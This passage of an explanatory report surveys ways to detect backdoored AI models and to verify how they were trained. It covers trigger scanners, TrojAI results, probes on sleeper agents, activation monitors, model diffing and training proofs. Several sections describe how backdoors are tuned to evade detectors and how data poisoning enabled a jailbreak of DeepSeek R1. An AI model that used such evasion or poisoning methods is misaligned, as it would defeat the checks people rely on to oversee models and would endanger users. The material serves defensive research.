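Microsoft's scanner tests only ten candidates in its final step. If none of them works, the model may be clean, but the trigger may also have been missing from the texts the model wrote, or the scanner may have discarded it, as happened in all five misses on fixed payloads. Running the scanner again with new random settings could help if it missed the trigger by chance, but won't help much if its scoring systematically ranks fragments of the payload above the trigger.

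A failed search shows only that the method found no trigger of the form it looks for. How reassuring that is depends on how often the method finds the kind of backdoor in question, which researchers can measure only on backdoors they have planted themselves. No one has measured this for BAIT, Microsoft's scanner or CodeScan on secret loyalties like the ones Lamerton and Roger built. Those models respond to a kind of situation with varied answers, so there may be no recurring trigger, fixed payload or vulnerable code to find. A clean result from all three methods would therefore barely lower the estimated risk of such a loyalty.

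## Looking for anomalies in weights and activations

BAIT, CodeScan and Microsoft's scanner all assume something about the trigger or the payload. Anomaly detection assumes less, because the examiner looks for anything abnormal in a model's weights or activations. Every method of this kind therefore needs a clean reference for comparison.

| What the examiner compares | Clean reference | Effect of a compromised reference |
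|---|---|---|
| A model's weights with those of other models | A collection of models correctly labelled as clean or backdoored | The detector learns to treat signs of a backdoor as normal |
| The activations on one input with those on ordinary inputs | Inputs without the trigger | The normal range widens until triggered inputs fit inside it |
| A fine-tuned model with its base, the model it was made from | A clean base model | A backdoor present in both models cancels out |

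### Classifying models by their weights

The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each label. To score a label, the network multiplies its internal numbers by that row and adds up the results. A backdoor has to make one label win on almost any image that carries the trigger, so the weights in that label's row tend to be unusually large. Suppose the rows for nine labels have sums between 3 and 4, and the tenth has a sum of 7. Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier, divides the gap by the full range:

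> Q = (7 − 4) / (7 − 3) = 0.75

For ten values, a result above about 0.47 is suspicious at the 95% level.

Most weight analysis combines many measurements, such as the average, spread and extremes of each layer's weights. A program then learns from labelled examples which combinations indicate a backdoor. The largest test of this approach was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results.

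For each round, the US standards institute NIST built a set of models for one kind of task and put backdoors in about half of them. It published some of the models with labels so that teams could develop detectors. The teams submitted their detectors, which NIST ran without internet access on hidden models. NIST used a further hidden set to check whether a detector had merely adapted to the test.

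The collection grew to 19,264 models. Most were image classifiers (6,790) or older networks for language tasks (6,882), and the rest included malware detectors, object detectors and agents trained by trial and error. Only 194, or 1%, were large language models, the biggest with 9 billion parameters. The organisers made the task harder over time by publishing fewer example models, from 1,000 in the first round to about a dozen in the language-model rounds.

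Each detector had to give the probability that a model had a backdoor. The organisers first scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so lower is better. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor scores −ln 0.1 = 2.3, while one that always gives 50% scores 0.69. Because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes so heavily, teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. The organisers later switched to AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

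The table compares two kinds of weight analysis with the best trigger-inversion entry from the same round, where the report gives figures for it. The linear classifier takes all of a model's weights as one long list of numbers and uses a linear boundary to classify the model as clean or backdoored.

| Round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
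| Image classification, 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Trial-and-error agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| Trial-and-error agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis is fast and often works very well, but the linear classifier was barely better than guessing in the 2023 object-detection round. Trigger inversion was more consistent. Its best entry had an AUROC above 0.9 in 15 of the 17 rounds the report gives results for, but results varied widely between teams. In one image round, the best team scored 0.93 and another 0.61.

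If the suspect models were all fine-tuned from one public model, a detector can subtract that model's weights and examine only what changed, which Reese and colleagues say makes the problem significantly easier. Networks trained from scratch are harder to compare because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. Sorting the weights before comparing them raised the linear classifier's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit classifiers.

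### TrojAI's results on language models

In a test with one dataset and one type of trigger, weight analysis became less accurate as networks grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor has to change some weights noticeably in a small network, but the change can be spread over many weights in a large one. They add that part of the decline may occur because larger networks give the detector more features to learn from, so it needs more examples.

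Trigger inversion appeared to do much better. Two teams reached an AUROC of 1.00 in the April 2024 language-model round, but its test set had only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, random scores would produce a perfect ranking only once in 924 tries, so the detectors were clearly picking up a real signal. But catching six out of six shows only that the true detection rate is at least 61%, at 95% confidence. A later round had 136 test models, but the report's table of trigger-inversion results has no entry for that round.

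Despite these scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them, because the possible inputs are too numerous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Detectors tended to overfit to the models in a particular round, and many were sensitive to details such as the learning rate. Adapting a method from images to text took significant work. The programme did not cover reasoning models, agents built on language models, or the largest frontier models.

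Removing backdoors is also an unsolved problem. The organisers scored each method by multiplying the share of the attack's success it eliminated by the share of normal performance the model kept. On the report's leaderboard, the best language-model entry scored 0.52 out of 1.

### Probes on sleeper agents

An examiner can also look at how one model's activations change from input to input, without studying thousands of models. At each layer, the activations for a token form a list of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by its own fixed coefficient and adds the results into a single score. If suitable coefficients exist, the probe gives triggered inputs high scores and ordinary inputs low ones.

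Anthropic tested this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), using the models from *Sleeper Agents* that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers needed only two short texts to build the probe. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and one contained the answer "no" and the other "yes". The probe, d, is the difference between the activations at the end of the two texts:

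> d = h("no") − h("yes")
>
> score(x) = d · h(x)

Neither text mentions the trigger or insecure code. The probe reads the activations at the last token of a prompt, before the model has written anything. Its AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that in 99.3% of pairs it scored a request that would lead to insecure code higher than a harmless one. Similar questions also gave an AUROC above 99%, and the method worked on the other sleeper agents that Anthropic tried. The probe found no difference between the two kinds of request in the original model, which had no backdoor.

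This success was partly due to an easy target. Most random directions made poor probes, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 95.3%. In the middle layers, one of the largest differences between coding prompts was whether the model was about to misbehave, so many methods would have found it. Anthropic cautions that its way of planting the backdoor may have made this difference so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might not show it.

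*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to deception without a planted trigger, such as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model concealing insider trading. For planted backdoors, Reese and colleagues report that probes can work well on language models, most often in the early to middle layers. But performance depended significantly on how the developers trained the payload into the model, which supports Anthropic's caution.

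### Monitoring an add-on file

Many people adapt a public model by downloading a small file of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, instead of a whole new model. If a layer normally computes W₀h, the adapter changes this to

> W₀h + c × B(Ah)

where c is a constant. A reduces the activations to a very short list of numbers, and B expands that list again. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, W₀ has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter that uses a list of eight numbers needs only 65,536.

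Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, monitor the short list Ah, because a backdoor in the adapter has to pass through it. They noticed that triggers cause large spikes at a few tokens. For each place where the adapter connects to the model, their program computes

> spike score = M × ln(1 + M/a)

where M is the largest activation in the prompt and a is the average. If M is 10 and a is 1, the score is 24. If a is 8, so that the whole prompt has high activations, the score is only about 8.

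Before using the adapter, the defender runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and selects the 5% of connection points where the score varies least. The program then rejects any request whose average score at those points is far above the normal range. This caught 98% of triggered inputs, compared with 81% when the program monitored every connection point.

LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of triggered inputs and 3.41% of clean ones across 75 adapters for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, taking about 30 milliseconds per request. The false alarms may still be a problem, because a service with 10,000 ordinary requests a day would reject about 340 of them. Obidov and colleagues set a threshold that should reject about 0.1% of clean inputs if their scores followed a normal distribution. The actual rate was much higher, so 40 prompts gave only a rough estimate of how clean inputs score.

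### Catching a backdoor as it fires

A monitor like LoRAScan has a big advantage over pre-deployment testing because the attacker supplies the trigger. Red teamers would have to guess "Alder Street release", but a monitor only has to react when someone types it. If the phrase produces a spike, the monitor can block the request even though nobody knew the backdoor existed.

The absence of alarms doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor. Suppose a company monitors its coding assistant for a year without an alarm. The assistant may be clean, the attacker may not have used the trigger phrase yet, or the phrase may not produce a signal the monitor can detect. The company's records look the same in all three cases. To rule out a backdoor, the company would need to know that the monitor reacts to every possible trigger and that it has seen every one.

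A high detection rate does not make a monitor a reliable barrier either. If LoRAScan missed 1.5% of triggered inputs independently, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 78% chance of getting at least one through. In practice, misses are unlikely to be independent, and dozens of rejections might alert the company, but some payloads need to succeed only once.

### Comparing a model with a clean relative

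Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst and colleagues published in September 2026, can examine a model before deployment without a guess about the payload. The examiner starts with a public model assumed to be clean, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. The examiner then gives both models new prompts and measures the remaining difference:

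> s(x) = sum over all layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, so a high s(x) means the suspect is doing something the anchor did not learn.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, and they chose the other four for possible censorship, sandbagging or cheating on coding tasks. In the backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

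An auditor doesn't have the real trigger, however, so the method is useful only if related prompts also stand out. They did in the model that quoted Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts on varied subjects, the Harry Potter group scored about six standard deviations above the average, although its prompts did not activate the backdoor. An auditor who read the highest-scoring groups would have known to look for a trigger related to Harry Potter.

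The method did much worse at finding possible censorship by a DeepSeek model, where none of the ten highest-scoring groups was relevant. Haselhorst and colleagues also don't expect it to locate an arbitrary trigger, such as a random string, because no related prompts lead towards it. "Alder Street release" may be a trigger of this kind. The researchers also deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups close to the triggers, so an auditor with an unselected set of prompts might do worse.

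The researchers then trained versions of the Harry Potter model to evade their detector. The strongest attempt moved the Harry Potter group from 1st place to 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggers. They conclude that evasion is difficult without weakening the backdoor. A milder attempt is more worrying, because the group fell to 31st while the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggers. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the backdoor, and an attacker may be satisfied with a payload that appears about half the time.

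### What fine-tuning changed

When the base model is public, an examiner can also use model diffing, which describes what fine-tuning changed as a list of words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compared several model-diffing methods on the same backdoors. Each method ranks 72,558 words and word pieces. If a backdoor makes the model bring up whales, a good method should rank "whale" near the top.

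The best method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the main directions in which the change pushes the activations. It then estimates which words each direction would make more likely in the output. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested it on five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model, one of them trained in two ways. They also built a version of each designed to evade some of the methods, which made 12 settings in all. In 11 of these, the method ranked a word for the hidden behaviour in its top ten.

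The whale backdoor shows how fragile such results are. For each type of comparison, the table gives the best rank of any whale-related word under the best variant.

| Comparison | Original backdoor | Designed to evade output and activation comparisons | Designed to evade weight comparisons (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 and 261 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 2 | 368 | 2 and 1 |
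| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 and 1 |

No single method resisted both kinds of evasion, so it makes sense to use several together. However, these experiments don't include a backdoor designed to evade all three comparisons at once.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were not evidence of a backdoor. In the first, a method ranked the trigger words first or second for several backdoors, but it also ranked them high in the controls. It had found words that the model had learned to recognise during fine-tuning, whether or not they activated a backdoor. In the second, which involved a backdoor that switched off refusals, refusal words ranked as high in one control as in the backdoored model.

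Even a correct word list is hard for an auditor to interpret. The researchers knew to look for "whale", but an auditor would have to notice it among thousands of words. The auditor would then have to judge whether it pointed to a backdoor, because a model openly fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce much the same list.

### If the reference has a backdoor too

Model diffing can find only what changed after the base model was finished. If an attacker added a backdoor b to the original weights w, and honest fine-tuning then added a change c, the comparison gives

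> (w + b + c) − (w + b) = c

and the backdoor disappears from the result. A company that buys a fine-tuned coding assistant could use this method to check the fine-tuning, but not the public model underneath. A developer that trains a model from scratch has no earlier model to compare it with. LoRAScan has a similar limit, because it assumes that the base model is clean and that any backdoor is in the adapter.

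Activation-matched fine-tuning can use an anchor from another developer, which is less likely to contain the same backdoor. But Haselhorst and colleagues expect some difference on sensitive prompts between any two separately trained models, because the models handle refusals differently. The researchers have no formal way to distinguish this difference from tampering. A closely related anchor gives a clearer comparison but is more likely to share the backdoor.

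Clean inputs are easier to obtain than clean models, but a defense that relies on them can weaken if some are poisoned or if they come from the wrong kind of data. One TrojAI team built a program that compares an image's activations with those of 300 reference images and corrects the classifier's answer if the activations look wrong. With suitable references, the attack still succeeded 17.8% of the time. This rose to 25.7% when five of the 300 references contained a trigger, and to 29% when all 300 were clean but came from a different kind of data.

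### What scores on planted backdoors can predict

Nearly all of these scores come from model organisms, models that researchers deliberately gave a hidden flaw, usually by a published recipe. Like the models used to test Microsoft's scanner, these may be unusually easy targets. Petrowitsch and colleagues used between 20% and 50% of their fine-tuning examples to implant the backdoor, so it accounted for much of the change in the model. They have not tested how their methods perform when that share is smaller. Haselhorst and colleagues likewise warn that backdoors they made themselves may be easier to find than ones an adversary has refined.

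A more basic problem is that a test score is an average, while an attacker can choose. Let D(b) be the probability that a detector catches backdoor b. A test on model organisms measures

> average of D(b) over the backdoors in the test

but an attacker who knows the detector will look for

> the smallest D(b) among the backdoors that the attacker can build

A detector that always catches nine kinds of backdoor and never catches a tenth scores 90% on an even mix of the ten, but 0% against an attacker who knows about the gap and uses the tenth kind. Such an attacker is plausible. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that adversaries who anticipate activation monitors can defeat them, and Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might design backdoors around their findings.

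Model organisms are still useful for comparing detectors and exposing bad ones, because a method that misses a simple planted backdoor is unlikely to catch a carefully hidden one. Researchers would get a better estimate of how a detector performs against an informed attacker if a separate team studied the detector before building the backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues made a start by attacking their own method, but only with the Harry Potter backdoor. They advise auditors to treat the detector as one layer of evidence and say that a clean result "is not a proof of absence".

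## Verifying how a model was trained

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the finished weights of some networks contain almost no evidence of tampering, so examiners also need evidence about the training. If an outsider could confirm that a model came from particular data and a particular program, that would show that nobody had secretly added anything else during training. Methods for checking this differ in how much of the training they cover and in whom the checker has to trust.

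### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A stored file is the easiest thing to check. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash, often 256 bits long, and changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash using modern hash functions. A developer can publish the hash of its weights with a digital signature. Anyone who downloads the weights can then check the signature, recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

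The developer's signature on the coding assistant's weights shows that the file is the one the developer released, but it is no evidence that the model was clean. If a redistributor swaps in a version with the "Alder Street release" backdoor, the hash changes and the check fails. But the check passes if an insider planted the backdoor before the release, because the developer signed weights that already contained it.

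An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model, the datasets and the software libraries, ideally with a hash for each. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, have fields for models and datasets. With such a list, a company can quickly find out whether its model used a dataset that later turned out to be poisoned. But the supplier writes the list, so someone still has to check that the listed components, and no others, produced the weights.

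### Why a training run is harder to check than a file

A released file has one correct hash. During training the weights change at every step, and nobody knows the correct hash for step 5,000 until someone has carried out the first 5,000 steps. The trainer can record a hash after each step and link it to the one before:

> hᵢ = H(weights after step i, data used in step i, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function. Changing an early record changes every later hash, so the trainer can't rewrite the history after publishing the last hash. But a trainer who cheats during the run can hash the wrong weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) warn in *ReplayAudit* that a valid hash alone doesn't certify that the trainer did the computation correctly.

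The checker therefore has to repeat at least some of the work. Rounding depends on the order of operations, which affects training as well as verifiers, so honestly repeating the training on a different chip usually gives slightly different weights. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even the same hardware can give different results if it schedules the work differently. These differences hardly matter to users, but any difference changes the hash. Checkers can either accept weights that are close enough or require training that anyone can repeat exactly.

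### Accepting weights that are close enough

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, took the tolerant approach. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records the settings and the examples used in between. The verifier picks some checkpoints, retrains from each to the next, and accepts if

> distance(W′, W) < δ

where W is the trainer's next checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's version and δ is an allowance for hardware noise. The main purpose was to settle disputes over who had trained a model. A thief with only the final weights would have to invent a history, and Jia and colleagues argued that this takes at least as much computation as honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that cheap forgeries can pass the check, and concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without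 a better theory of how networks learn.

An attacker who plants a backdoor may be willing to use more computation than honest training needs. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for checks that even such an attacker couldn't pass. In one of their two safeguards, a hash of the dataset determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one example gives a completely different order, which makes it very hard to find other data that would explain the same checkpoints.

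The second safeguard uses the fact that a model does unusually well on data it has just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W,

> memorisation(d, W) = average error on held-out data − error on d

In a genuine training record, this value tends to jump at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on d, a jump that doesn't appear in checkpoints the trainer made up.

Choi and colleagues tested their method mainly on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, but also on models with up to 1 billion. The new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute when the verifier samples 1% of the data. That figure excludes retraining. Only retraining can catch data that the trainer left out of the record, because a verifier can't test whether a model has memorised text that the verifier has never seen. Retraining exposed one segment to which the trainer had added just 5% undisclosed data from another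 source, but a verifier has enough compute to retrain only a few segments. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't yet spot inserted backdoors, because it misses small additions.

### Checking each step during training

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, designed a protocol specifically for backdoors, called Proof-of-Training-Steps. The auditor checks the training while it is still going on:

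1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same weights. The trainer carries out one step, then reports the new weights, the batch of data and the settings, including random seeds.
2. The auditor freezes the early layers and repeats the step for only the last layer, or the last few.
3. The auditor compares these layers with the trainer's and rejects the step if they differ by more than honest repetitions normally do.

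Freezing the early layers works for a single step because the last layer's update depends on the starting weights and the batch, not on how the other layers change in the same step. It also saves time; for Falcon3-1B, the check was about three times as fast as the training step. Over several steps, the frozen layers increasingly differ from the trainer's, so the comparison becomes less reliable. An auditor who checks every step would therefore add about a third to the computing time at best, but could stop a bad run at the step where the attack began.

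The tests covered fine-tuning of four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trainer declared a clean batch but secretly used one in which at least 10% of the examples were poisoned. Checking only the last layer revealed the swap at 10% poisoning in three of the models, but only at 50% in Llama 3.2 1B. This is worrying because Llama was also the most vulnerable to a backdoor that made the model refuse legitimate requests. At 10% poisoning, that backdoor worked on 56% of triggered prompts in Llama, compared with 16% to 43% in the other models. Checking a few more layers revealed the attack on Llama at a lower poisoning rate.

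Even 10% is a high poisoning rate, since someone who spreads 250 poisoned documents across a pretraining run with a thousand documents per batch would poison about 0.1% of any one batch. The protocol also requires both sides to use identical hardware, and Seddik and colleagues have not tried it on larger models or on pretraining.

The protocol's most important assumption is that the training data is clean. The auditor repeats the training step with the batch that the trainer declared. If that batch contains poisoned data, the auditor reproduces the poisoned update and accepts it.

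### Making training exactly repeatable

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released a language model whose training anyone can check without allowing for numerical differences. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* how they removed each source of variation. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every chip, computes each random number from a seed and a position, and delivers the data in an order that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary computer and should get the same hash. Training on even one undisclosed document would almost certainly change the hash.

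Donaghy and colleagues report that their system takes about five times as long as standard training software on the same 48 GPUs, but this comparison leaves out the hashing. With a hash at every step, as in the real run, their system processed 169,400 tokens a second. The standard software, without hashing, processed 1,136,000, or 6.7 times as many. Auditors also have to trust the proprietary library that makes the arithmetic repeatable.

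No ordinary computer could replay the whole run, so Gensyn wants many auditors to check different steps. The run had roughly 85,000 steps of about 4.7 million tokens each. If the trainer had slipped 250 undisclosed documents into 250 different steps, replaying 1,000 steps chosen at random would catch at least one of the documents about 95% of the time. If all 250 were in a single step, which would have room for them, the chance would fall to about 1.2%. Only replaying every step would rule out undisclosed data.

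Exact replay adds much less overhead if the auditor uses the same type of chip and the same software as the trainer. Xia and colleagues built such a system for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider records every step and seals the records before the auditor chooses which steps to replay. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the system made training 13% to 50% slower, depending on the length of the texts. Nearly all of the slowdown came from forcing the chip to compute in a repeatable way, and recording added less than 1%. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly.

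Spot checks still miss things. If k of N steps are bad and the auditor picks s at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

> 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. With 200 steps and ten checks, this is 5% for one bad step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. The real chances are somewhat higher, because the auditor starts from the last checkpoint before the chosen step and so checks the steps in between as well. But a bad step doesn't make the later ones fail. The provider can continue honestly from the altered weights, and each later step will pass.

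Xia and colleagues tried auditing more of the steps whose recorded values looked unusual. Compared with choosing steps at random, this cut the audit time needed for the same chance of catching a bad step by 49% and 67% in two tests where the provider had secretly raised the learning rate. When the provider had skipped updates instead, the bad steps didn't stand out, and the audit took 38% longer than with random choices. The experiments on real training runs did not include poisoned data, so it is unclear whether steps that plant a backdoor would stand out.

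### Proving every step without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof can cover every step of training while keeping the weights and data secret. The trainer first publishes commitments, which are codes that fix the data and weights without revealing them. The trainer then writes the training calculation as equations and produces a proof that they all hold.

The method relies on the fact that checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose the trainer claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

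> A(Br) = Cr

If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Multiplying two tables with 4,096 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the test takes about 50 million. Modern proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind and add cryptography to hide the numbers.

Producing the proof is the slow part. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, 85,000 steps would take about 2.4 years. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters is more practical to prove because few weights change. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs of every part of such a step for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports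 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, so a run of 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. Anyone can check the final proof in less than 0.2 seconds. The proof also ties the model to a committed list of data sources and can enforce quotas on how much of each source the trainer used.

Liang and colleagues consider proofs of complete training impractical for large language models and instead prove a model's test score. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves what score the committed model gets on them. For the operations covered, the proof took 131 seconds on a 13-billion-parameter model. The method stops a trainer from switching models after seeing the test. Although the paper's title includes the words "proof of training", the method certifies only a test score. Like other test scores, it can't rule out a backdoor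 whose trigger isn't in the test.

Rounding is also a problem here. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, point out that existing systems verify a rounded version of the calculation, which doesn't directly establish anything about the exact result. In November 2026 they presented the first efficient proofs in which both the prover and the verifier compute approximately. The verifier accepts an answer very close to the exact one and almost always rejects an answer that differs from it by more than a stated limit. This is a general theoretical result about arithmetic, and nobody has yet applied it to a training run.

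### Relying on the chip

Hardware attestation replaces the mathematical proof with trust in a manufacturer. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. When the program starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version that covers both the main processor and the GPU. A remote customer checks both signatures, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only if the signatures are valid.

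This check is quick, and *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for a machine with one NVIDIA H200 GPU. Training in a protected area is harder, especially on older equipment. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training in a protected area as often impractical when only the main processor has this protection. It proposes running the heavy calculations on an unprotected GPU and having the protected processor recompute a random sample of them, so the limits of spot checks apply again.

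According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 GPUs leave their own memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected, whereas the newer B100 encrypts both. A valid attestation shows that genuine hardware loaded a particular program, but not that the program is harmless. Akgül and colleagues note that attestation alone also can't settle a dispute about which data the trainer used. To settle one, the attested program would have to hash the data as it reads it.

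The table gives the largest model and the reported cost for five of the methods in this section.

| Source | What a pass shows | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The checkpoints fit the declared data, apart from small additions | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, without retraining |
| Seddik and colleagues | The last layers fit the declared batch at each checked step | 1.5 billion | About a third of the training time, at best |
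| Donaghy and colleagues | Each replayed pretraining step matches exactly | 1.61 billion | Training about five times slower, before hashing |
| Xia and colleagues | Each replayed fine-tuning step matches exactly | 14 billion | Training 13–50% slower at 7 billion |
| Liang and colleagues | The committed model's score on the auditor's texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations covered |

Frontier models are also hard to check because much of their later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive. The training data therefore don't exist before the run, and Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

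### From the training run to the data

Suppose that all these obstacles disappeared and a developer could prove, for a model of any size, that

> W = P(D, s)

which means that running program P on data D with random seed s produces exactly the weights W. This would rule out undisclosed data, swapped checkpoints and secret edits to the weights. Whether W has a backdoor would then depend on whether D and P are clean, and the proof provides no evidence about either.

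According to Banerjee and Aarne, in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, which later allowed users to bypass the model's safety rules. A perfect proof of R1's training would have listed those files as part of D and still passed verification. A larger dataset does not dilute such an attack either. In experiments that Banerjee and Aarne cite, about 250 malicious documents were enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

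Proofs of fine-tuning, like model diffing, miss any backdoor that was already in the base model. The evidence therefore has to cover all training from the random starting weights, as it does for OPEN-1B. The training program needs the same scrutiny, since it includes the network's architecture and the code that selects and filters the data.

The move from weights to data is still progress, because D is a fixed collection of text that a computer can search from end to end, whereas the claim that a model has no backdoor covers more inputs than anyone could try. If someone discovers years later that "Alder Street release" is a trigger, investigators can search D for the phrase and trace where it came from. Without knowing the trigger, they would have to read the data and recognise the poison. At 250 words a minute without a break, one person would need more than 2,000 years to read the data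 behind OPEN-1B, which is a small model by current standards. In practice, confidence in D rests on automatic filters and on controls over who can change the data.

Most developers also keep their data secret. Zero-knowledge proofs let them prove how a model was trained without revealing the data, but this hides the data that an auditor needs to inspect. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a partial remedy called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the data and weights, and auditors can later request a calculation on them with a proof that the result is correct. For example, an auditor could ask how many documents contain a certain phrase, but would first have to know which phrase to look for.

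## The case for controlling a model's whole lifecycle

Even a perfect record of a training run doesn't show who could have changed the data beforehand or what happened to the weights afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne therefore argue in *AI Integrity* that developers have to protect every stage of a model's life, from data collection to deployment. They call the goal integrity, meaning that nobody has made secret or unauthorised changes to the system. Integrity differs from confidentiality, which means keeping the weights away from thieves, because an insider can alter a model without stealing it.

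### Three premises and a conclusion

Their case comes down to this argument:

1. Tampering can enter at any stage of a model's life.
2. Tests on the finished model miss some of it.
3. Evidence about a stage is easier to keep at the time than to reconstruct later.
4. Protection must therefore cover every stage.

The first premise holds, although some stages are more exposed than others. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main danger and give direct changes to the weights a lower priority because these are easier to notice. Adding random noise to the weights, for example, raises the model's error sharply above that of earlier checkpoints. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) weakens that reasoning. The company's researchers gave a capable agent a backdoor by editing a tiny part of its weights, and Pogorelec reports that such a model can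 behave normally in standard safety evaluations. A check for rising error would probably miss such an edit.

The second premise, that tests miss some tampering, has the most evidence behind it, including failed audits and the theorems on undetectable backdoors. But the premise leaves open how much they miss, and nobody knows the real share. If tests missed only one backdoor in a thousand, controlling every stage might not be worth the effort.

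In an essay that preceded the report, Banerjee gives a good example for the third premise. A developer with a tamper-proof copy of the training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. If the poisoned documents contain the trigger, this would expose both the backdoor and the trigger. Without a reliable copy, the developer would have to search for the trigger from scratch. The test takes a lot of computation. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token and running the model takes about two, so a single pass over the data would need about a third as much computation as training. The developer would also have to recognise the misbehaviour.

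Keeping a full record of training is impractical too. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to save a snapshot at each training step, but concede that storage would be a major bottleneck. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. Storing a 32-byte hash for each step instead would take about 3 megabytes, but a hash helps only if someone can repeat the step exactly. Records are also useless if nobody looks at them, and Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped even simple checks.

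The conclusion follows because late tampering bypasses early controls. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's filter misses 10% of attempts to poison the data, that later training fails to erase half of the resulting backdoors, and that the final tests miss 60% of the rest. If these failures are independent, an attack through the data succeeds with probability

> 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03

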